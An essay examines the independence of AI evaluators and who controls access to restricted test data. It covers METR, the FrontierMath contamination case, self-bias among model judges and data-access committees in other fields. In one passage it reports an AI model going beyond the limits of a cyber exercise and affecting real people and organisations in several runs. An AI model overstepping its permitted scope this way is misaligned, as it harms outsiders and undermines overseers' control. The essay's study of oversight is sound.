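*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

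The October review makes it harder to believe that these ties stop METR from saying unwelcome things. The ties could still affect which questions METR asks, and readers can't detect that from its answers. Gyges's complaint about authority still holds because METR stays at Anthropic by agreement.

OpenAI also seems to have chosen somewhat familiar assessors, since Apollo and METR had both worked with the company before. That's partly because few groups have the necessary skills, and an experienced assessor wastes less of a six-week visit. So we can't tell from these choices whether OpenAI also avoids hostile assessors.

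### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Criticism also depends on insiders who are willing to talk to assessors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the Associated Press that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

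In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and unsure what the rules were. Outside assessors would then get shorter answers to their questions from employees. This evidence comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, so it is a reason to ask the remaining staff rather than proof. OpenAI may also have had a breach to deal with, but even then, clear written rules about what employees can tell assessors would help both sides.

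### FrontierMath

A sponsor can get access to a test's questions simply by paying for them. The best documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The problems can't hurt anyone, so the only reason to keep them private is contamination. The case unfolded as follows:

1. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owned the results. The contract stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the funding.
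2. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced the test without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.
3. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in an updated version of its paper at about the same time.
4. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI then confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.
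5. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also said it was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

Epoch AI later ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used an earlier set of problems and might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

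FrontierMath is direct evidence about evaluation data, and it shows vetting for contamination giving access to the wrong party. The company with the most to gain from knowing the questions had them, while a sceptical mathematician with no stake in the score didn't. Even if having the answers didn't change o3's score, it made the score less convincing. The secrecy also kept contributors from objecting or refusing to take part while that could still have made a difference, and none of this required Epoch AI to reject a critic.

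Epoch AI's remedy of withholding fifty problems from the sponsor is a good one. If the sponsor's model does much worse on those problems than on similar ones the sponsor has seen, something is probably wrong. But fifty problems are enough to detect only a large difference, and outsiders still have to trust Epoch AI to run the comparison. Telling contributors who is paying before they start would take almost no effort.

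### Companies that sell training data and rank models

An evaluator's financial ties can influence its tests even without a secret contract. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* looks at companies that sell training data to AI developers and then rank those developers' models on private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, which helped build *Humanity's Last Exam* and runs a ranking called SEAL. Scale AI's customers include OpenAI and Cohere, which gives it a reason to write tests that suit them. The post doesn't show that Scale AI has done so, but it suggests that evaluators declare their financial ties and keep data sales separate from evaluation, as financial firms have to do with their own conflicting businesses.

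*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that scores could be biased even if everyone is honest, because the same experts may write training answers and later judge the models. To simulate this, the experimenters used the AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the experts at two rival companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the new models' replies to 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39% of the time.

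From this the post calculates a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes. With only two judges and two models, a bias in one judge is enough to make both look biased. GPT-4o split its votes almost evenly, so perhaps only Claude favoured its own pupil, or perhaps Claude's pupil was better and GPT-4o marked it down. The experiment shows that changing the judge can change the ranking, but not which judge is biased. Human experts might behave differently.

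Outsiders could investigate that kind of bias if they could see the questions and the judges' scores. Refusing them access therefore does more harm when the test's owner depends on the companies it ranks. SecureBio licenses its tests to AI companies and evaluates Anthropic's models, so a list of who pays it, and for what, would help readers of its results.

### The US list of trusted partners

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the Trump administration had started to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen for themselves, but partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, a similar OpenAI scheme, now needed the government's approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

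The list of approved partners is unpublished. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of this "trusted partner" programme may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, because it gives companies access to the most advanced models before the public.

Glasswing's partners are not critics of the models, so the partner list is not mainly a way to screen out critics. But if nobody can see the selection criteria, an organisation that has criticised the administration cannot tell whether that criticism counted against it.

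A test owner that needed government approval for each recipient could promise a critic a fair hearing, with reasons and an appeal, and then be unable to provide either.

### Early access for the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute often tests models before their release, and it has published findings unfavourable to developers. On August 4, 2026, it reported on a cybersecurity exercise that required Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left the internet connection on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

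Seven weeks later, the institute reportedly did not receive new models from either company. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked the companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. Neither company had replied to Kelly by publication.

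The reported facts suggest that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for its August report. The US government made the request, which also covered OpenAI, and a senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Kelly, the request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban.

The institute kept its relationship with Anthropic. On October 23 Anthropic published its own study of the August incident alongside an independent report by the institute. In the December letter to MPs, White wrote that Anthropic values its work with the institute and looks forward to continuing it.

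A delay can still weaken criticism. If the institute gets a model only after its release, it can't persuade the developer to hold the model back. It could test the public version, but only with the usual safeguards on. The institute had its government's backing and a record of competent testing, but neither prevented the delay when a more powerful government wanted access first.

### Refusals because of an applicant's views

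None of these is a documented case of an applicant being refused evaluation data because of their opinions. Anthropic's response to the British MPs came closest to a plain refusal, but the company gave a commercial reason, and the MPs had asked for evidence about its research, not for test questions.

The lack of a known case is not very reassuring, because such refusals probably don't usually become public. An owner can conceal its motive by giving a vague reason or saying nothing, and the critic may keep quiet too. Disputes are easier to notice when a resource has thousands of users, as with the virus database GISAID, whose operators have faced public complaints from scientists about lost access.

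Suppose you start with a 50% estimate that an owner turns away hostile critics. Let *q* be the chance that you would have heard about it if the owner did. If you hear nothing, your estimate should fall to (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*), which is about 17% if *q* is 80% but about 49% if *q* is only 5%.

For restricted tests, *q* is probably much closer to 5% than to 80%. The MPs' refusal is public because both sides stated their positions in letters, which the committee published. If the retired virologist asks for a test and nobody replies, there is no refusal letter to publish.

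## How access committees have worked in other fields

Reformers hope that a neutral committee would answer the retired virologist, give reasons and overlook the insults. Committees and regulators in other fields already decide on outsiders' requests for data. The evidence from those fields doesn't concern AI tests, and nobody seems to have tested a committee or regulator by sending it matched applications from a critic and a supporter. But genomics, drug trials and social media research show what changes when someone other than the data's owner decides, and the virus database GISAID shows what can go wrong when the owner decides.

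### Genomic data and the committee's voting rule

A person's genome can identify them and reveal information about their relatives, so many research databases release genetic data only to approved users. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* explains that a data access committee considers each request, and that applicants generally have to show a legitimate research purpose and suitable qualifications. The NIH's dbGaP is a well-known database of this kind.

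*From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) describes these committees as usually independent commissions, so an individual researcher doesn't decide who gets the data. That helps an applicant who wants to check the researcher's results, but it doesn't make the committee independent of the institution. The NIH's committees belong to an agency that also funds much of the research, which is partly why the Biosecurity Data Levels plan calls for an outside board and a neutral appeals process.

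McIntire reports more than 92,000 approved NIH requests but gives no refusal rate. Waiting times are easier to find. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, 80 respondents had obtained data from dbGaP. The first application took less than three months from start to finish for 37.5% of them, and three to four months for another 37.5%. Only about a third agreed that the process was easy, and the 80 don't include people who gave up or were refused.

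Committees for British dementia studies that share data through a common portal take a median of 28 days and a mean of 40 to decide on a request, according to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal*. But the portal closes a request if the committee hasn't replied within 200 days, so a committee can turn down an applicant without explanation by not replying.

Committees also reach decisions in different ways. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 41% of committees require unanimity, 41% vote by majority and 15% leave the final decision to the chair. The difference could matter a great deal to a critic. If an applicant has insulted one of five members, who will always refuse, and the other four each have an independent 80% chance of approving a good application, it will always fail under a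 unanimity rule but have about an 82% chance of passing by majority vote.

| Rule | Chance of approval | Chance if one member always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chair decides | 80% | 0% if that member is the chair, otherwise 80% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0% |

The 80% figure is invented, and real members talk to each other, which would make the results of the three rules more similar. But if approval must be unanimous, one member with a grudge can block an applicant, however independent the other four are. A committee for restricted tests should probably decide by majority vote and require members with conflicts of interest to step aside.

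The survey shows that committees follow different rules, but it didn't send them all the same application, so it can't show how often they would disagree about one. Some delays may have a mundane cause, as 71% of members said committee work wasn't explicitly in their job description. More than half of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month, so a small test owner's workload wouldn't be unusual.

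### Drug trials and the sponsor's results

Clinical trial data is a better place than genetic data to look for protection of critics, because a drug company can lose money when a stranger reanalyses its data, while a geneticist rarely does.

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 and partnered with Johnson & Johnson and the device maker Medtronic. By the time *The Open Translational Science in Schizophrenia (OPTICS) project* described it, YODA offered data from more than 250 trials. Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business, uses YODA as an independent review panel. The data statement of *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a report on a Janssen trial, gives the terms. Investigators and physicians can apply if they have a defined analysis plan, and the median response time for inquiries is 15 days. YODA doesn't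 support requests to use data in litigation or for commercial interests.

The ban on litigation excludes some of the people with the strongest reasons to look for mistakes, such as an expert working for patients who are suing over a side effect. Those people also have a reason to exaggerate what they find. They can still get documents if a court orders the company to hand them over, but a freelance reporter has no such alternative. If a test owner copied the YODA wording, somebody would have to decide whether a newspaper investigation counts as scientific research.

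The analysis plan could help a hostile applicant. If the virologist states in advance how they will judge each answer, the owner will find it harder to dismiss the result as cherry-picked. For a test of a few hundred questions, the plan might take a page.

Yale's first project shows that such an arrangement can produce findings unfavorable to the sponsor. Surgeons had alleged that Medtronic-sponsored trials understated the harms of Infuse, a bone-growth product used in spinal operations. Medtronic gave Yale its trial data and paid for a review, and Yale commissioned two outside teams. Both teams published in 2013 and found little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft. One also concluded that earlier journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

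But Medtronic volunteered for this, and Yale picked the reviewers, so no hostile outsider needed a panel's approval. Study 329 is a closer example. GSK's 2001 paper on the trial reported that the antidepressant paroxetine worked and was well tolerated in adolescents. A team of critics negotiated with the company for patient-level records, which they could view only through a laborious remote system. Their reanalysis, published in the *BMJ* in 2015, found the drug neither effective nor safe for that group. Critics can therefore get sponsors' data and publish damaging results from it, but this team had to bargain with the sponsor for access, so the case gives little support to panels.

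Neither case shows how often an independent panel approves requests from the sponsor's opponents. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018), the project's history of its first five years, has employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic among its 14 authors. They know the project well, but a count from someone who doesn't work with the companies would be better.

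### Social Science One

In 2018 two American academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One so that outside researchers could study Facebook's effect on elections without Facebook choosing who took part. Foundations paid for the research, academics reviewed the proposals, and Facebook supplied the data.

The academics chose the first researchers in 2019. Facebook, citing privacy, didn't release the full version of the main dataset until February 2020, and it added random noise to protect users. In 2021 the company admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users, after a professor, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that the numbers didn't match others Facebook had published.

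The selection may have been fair, but researchers could not make Facebook deliver the data, and for a long time they could not tell that some of it was missing. A test owner could also give an approved critic the wrong material by accident, for example by sending an old version of the answer key. IBBIS avoids this problem in the Paraphrase Project because it holds the sensitive files itself.

### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

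The European Union has since replaced some of this goodwill with a legal duty. Before the Digital Services Act, research of this kind depended on voluntary initiatives by the platforms, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains. Article 40 of the Act obliges platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study serious risks to society there. Researchers ask the platform directly for public data. For non-public data, a national regulator vets them:

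1. The researcher applies through an EU website, with a separate application for each platform.
2. The regulator in the researcher's own country may give an opinion, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines covered in 2025, that was Ireland's media regulator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
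3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either orders the platform to provide the data or tells the researcher why not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
4. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
5. If the platform loses, it can ask for mediation, which it has to pay for and which can last up to 40 working days.

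Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a platform's commercial concerns can change how researchers see the data but are not an automatic reason to refuse access. A similar rule would be useful for test owners. For instance, an owner who sells its questions could require researchers to view them in a reading room, but couldn't turn away a virologist simply because the questions are commercially valuable.

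Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only what they need, study the right kind of risk and publish their results for free. Applicants with a commercial tie can't qualify just by disclosing it. Under the Irish regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a civil society group that does scientific research for a public-interest mission may count as a research organisation. This partly answers the worry that the EU's definition leaves out campaigning organisations. Reporters and unaffiliated researchers can request only public data. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU, so the student in Nairobi could apply through a university if the project concerned risks in Europe.

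The duty to publish is almost the reverse of the non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's bio bounty. But the protection isn't complete, because vetted researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers or to anyone else not covered by the application. They also have to apply again to add a colleague or use the same data for another project.

### The first Article 40 results

*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to notes by Bruns (2026,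 *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the refusal of one of the first applications. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague, who worked at two Dutch universities, requested TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 would work. The group applied on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened, and the Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, because they had failed five of the seven conditions.

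One of the five was proof of affiliation. All three were university researchers, but their documents weren't in English or Irish, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists as the Irish authority's official languages. The regulator also wanted more detail on their independence from commercial interests, their security, the data and time periods they had asked for, and how they would publish without exposing personal data.

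There's no sign that the regulator refused Goanta and Iamnitchi in order to protect TikTok. They mostly blame their own application, which they prepared like a research grant, and think that such sensitive data deserves strict checks. They now advise involving a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start. Most unaffiliated critics have no such staff, so a neutral decision-maker can be harder for them to satisfy than a biased one that asks fewer questions.

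The written reasons allowed Goanta and Iamnitchi to publish a list of what went wrong, which later applicants can use to avoid the same mistakes. Applicants who heard nothing from AI companies in 2024 couldn't publish such a list. The regulators must also publish an overview of every order they make to a platform, but not of refusals, so outsiders will find it easier to count successful applications than refusals.

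The route for disputes favours the platforms. Only the platform can ask for mediation, although the regulator may invite the researcher to join. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that a platform can also contest an order through existing appeal routes in Irish law. The provision on vetted researchers in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the updated text of the relevant Irish law, requires written notice of a refusal but sets out no appeal for the researcher, who may have to go to court. The same arrangement for restricted tests would favour the wrong side, because the test's owner usually has more money and better lawyers than the person it turned down.

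Companies also decide who gets access to their public data, and their decisions differ widely. TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X rejected about three quarters, according to another of Bruns's conference reports. A high approval rate doesn't mean that researchers get what they need, and public posts are less sensitive than internal records, which limits the comparison with regulators, who on those figures approved a much smaller share than TikTok. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta weren't giving researchers adequate access to public data. It has since fined X in its first decision of this kind.

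### GISAID

GISAID, a nonprofit database of virus sequences, has by far the most open entry rule of these cases. Users have to identify themselves and accept its terms, but GISAID says it treats them equally whatever their scientific credentials. The reporter, the virologist and the student could probably all get in. GISAID has also drawn the most complaints, largely about what happened to users after it admitted them.

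In 2021 a dozen scientists told the journal *Science* about problems with a database of more than 700,000 coronavirus sequences. They described an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions, and angry phone calls or threatening legal letters when they fell foul of the rules against resharing data (*Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*, 2021). One of them, Angie Hinrichs of the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked for a direct data feed but instead lost her existing access to two convenient packaged files, according to a copy of the same report titled *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. She then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time.

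On March 21, 2023, GISAID emailed an international group studying the origins of COVID-19 to say it was suspending their accounts while it investigated complaints about how they had used certain data (GISAID, 2023). The group had analysed sequences from a Chinese team. According to The Hindu, one member tweeted the next day that the group had shared proof of its attempts to work with that team and that GISAID had restored its access. Science Chronicle (2025) reported that GISAID called the restoration a "show of goodwill" and said its review wasn't finished.

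François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested that GISAID might value the Chinese health authorities' trust more than a faster analysis by outsiders. He was speculating, but GISAID does have an incentive to keep the trust of the people who deposit data, because the database depends on them. SecureBio may have a similar incentive to keep the trust of AI companies, because they pay for its tests.

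The latest dispute involves Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2025) report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that on October 1, 2025, GISAID stopped updating the coronavirus file it had supplied since early 2020. GISAID told them its resources were limited and too few people were downloading a data package made from the file. Nextstrain (2025) replied that the package was a by-product, and that its public dashboard had received more than 36,000 unique visitors in seven months.

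GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's analysis itself and hand over the results. Bedford and Neher didn't think this would work, because they change their software continually and wanted to keep their analyses clearly separate from anyone else's. Having the data's owner run submitted code has the same drawbacks for a critic of a test, who may want to try new analyses frequently and may not want the owner to produce the results.

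GISAID gives a different account of these cases in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), which lists four people who lost special data feeds but kept ordinary access. GISAID accuses the first of sharing login details and passing data to people who hadn't accepted its terms. It says the second left a public dashboard out of date for long periods while still collecting data. The third, it says, promised to show only summary figures but published an interface that let anyone anonymously download details of more than 17 million viruses. The fourth is evidently Trevor Bedford of Nextstrain. In his case, GISAID describes low demand for the package and doesn't allege a breach of the rules. It says Bedford accepted its offer to run the analysis but never followed up.

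In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026), Bedford and Neher, with members of three other affected projects, reject GISAID's account of what the feed was for. Bedford and Neher had heard nothing further from GISAID since November and assumed that the feed wouldn't return.

If GISAID's first and third accusations are true, it had good reason to act, because it promises laboratories that it will control how others use the data they deposit. The published facts don't prove that it punished anyone for criticism. But GISAID wrote the rules, investigated the breaches and imposed the penalties. The second person on its list appealed to GISAID's own Compliance Board and lost. Readers therefore have no neutral finding to consult, which also hurts GISAID if it acted properly.

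Losing a data feed also does more harm when no other source has the same data. The average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID, according to GISAID's *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS−CoV−2 genetic sequence data* (2026). Nextstrain could still use sequences from open databases, though these cover fewer countries. A critic who loses access to a restricted test has no other source for it. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues for a database under the World Health Organization, with open but traceable access.

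Test owners could copy one of GISAID's methods. In a termination letter to the first person on its list, GISAID (2026) says it traced a leak using distinctive data it had added to the feed. A test owner could give each recipient a slightly different copy of the questions. The owner could then trace leaks without asking where anyone works, although this wouldn't undo the damage from a leaked answer.

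### What a committee for restricted tests could borrow

In these cases, a neutral selector did not help critics on its own. The teams that reviewed Infuse had the company's data and the freedom to publish, while Social Science One's researchers were chosen by academics but received a faulty dataset. Article 40 gives the regulator power over the platform and entitles refused applicants to reasons, but there is not yet evidence that anyone gains access under it. GISAID's users most needed a neutral body when they were about to lose access they already had, so a committee that decides only on admission would not have helped them.

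Restricted AI tests differ from these kinds of data in ways that should change the access rules. A privacy breach harms the people in the dataset, and a custodian can often reduce the risk by removing names, adding noise or releasing only totals. A custodian can't obscure a test question in the same way and still let a critic check whether the answer is right. But test questions rarely describe real people, so a committee could drop much of the paperwork that stopped the Dutch team. For questions that could help an attacker, the committee would need biosecurity experts instead of data protection officers, and would have to consider potential victims who have no connection to the dataset.

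A drug trial is still worth reanalysing after ten years, but Article 40's limit of 80 working days would be too long a wait for a test of a model that its developer may soon replace.

Each extra copy of an AI test slightly raises the risk of contamination, whereas genomic and clinical trial data remain just as useful however many researchers read them. A committee that controls access to a test may therefore have to turn away some qualified applicants, and it would tend to choose familiar ones. It could reserve some places for applicants with no tie to the test's owner, its sponsors or the companies whose models are tested.
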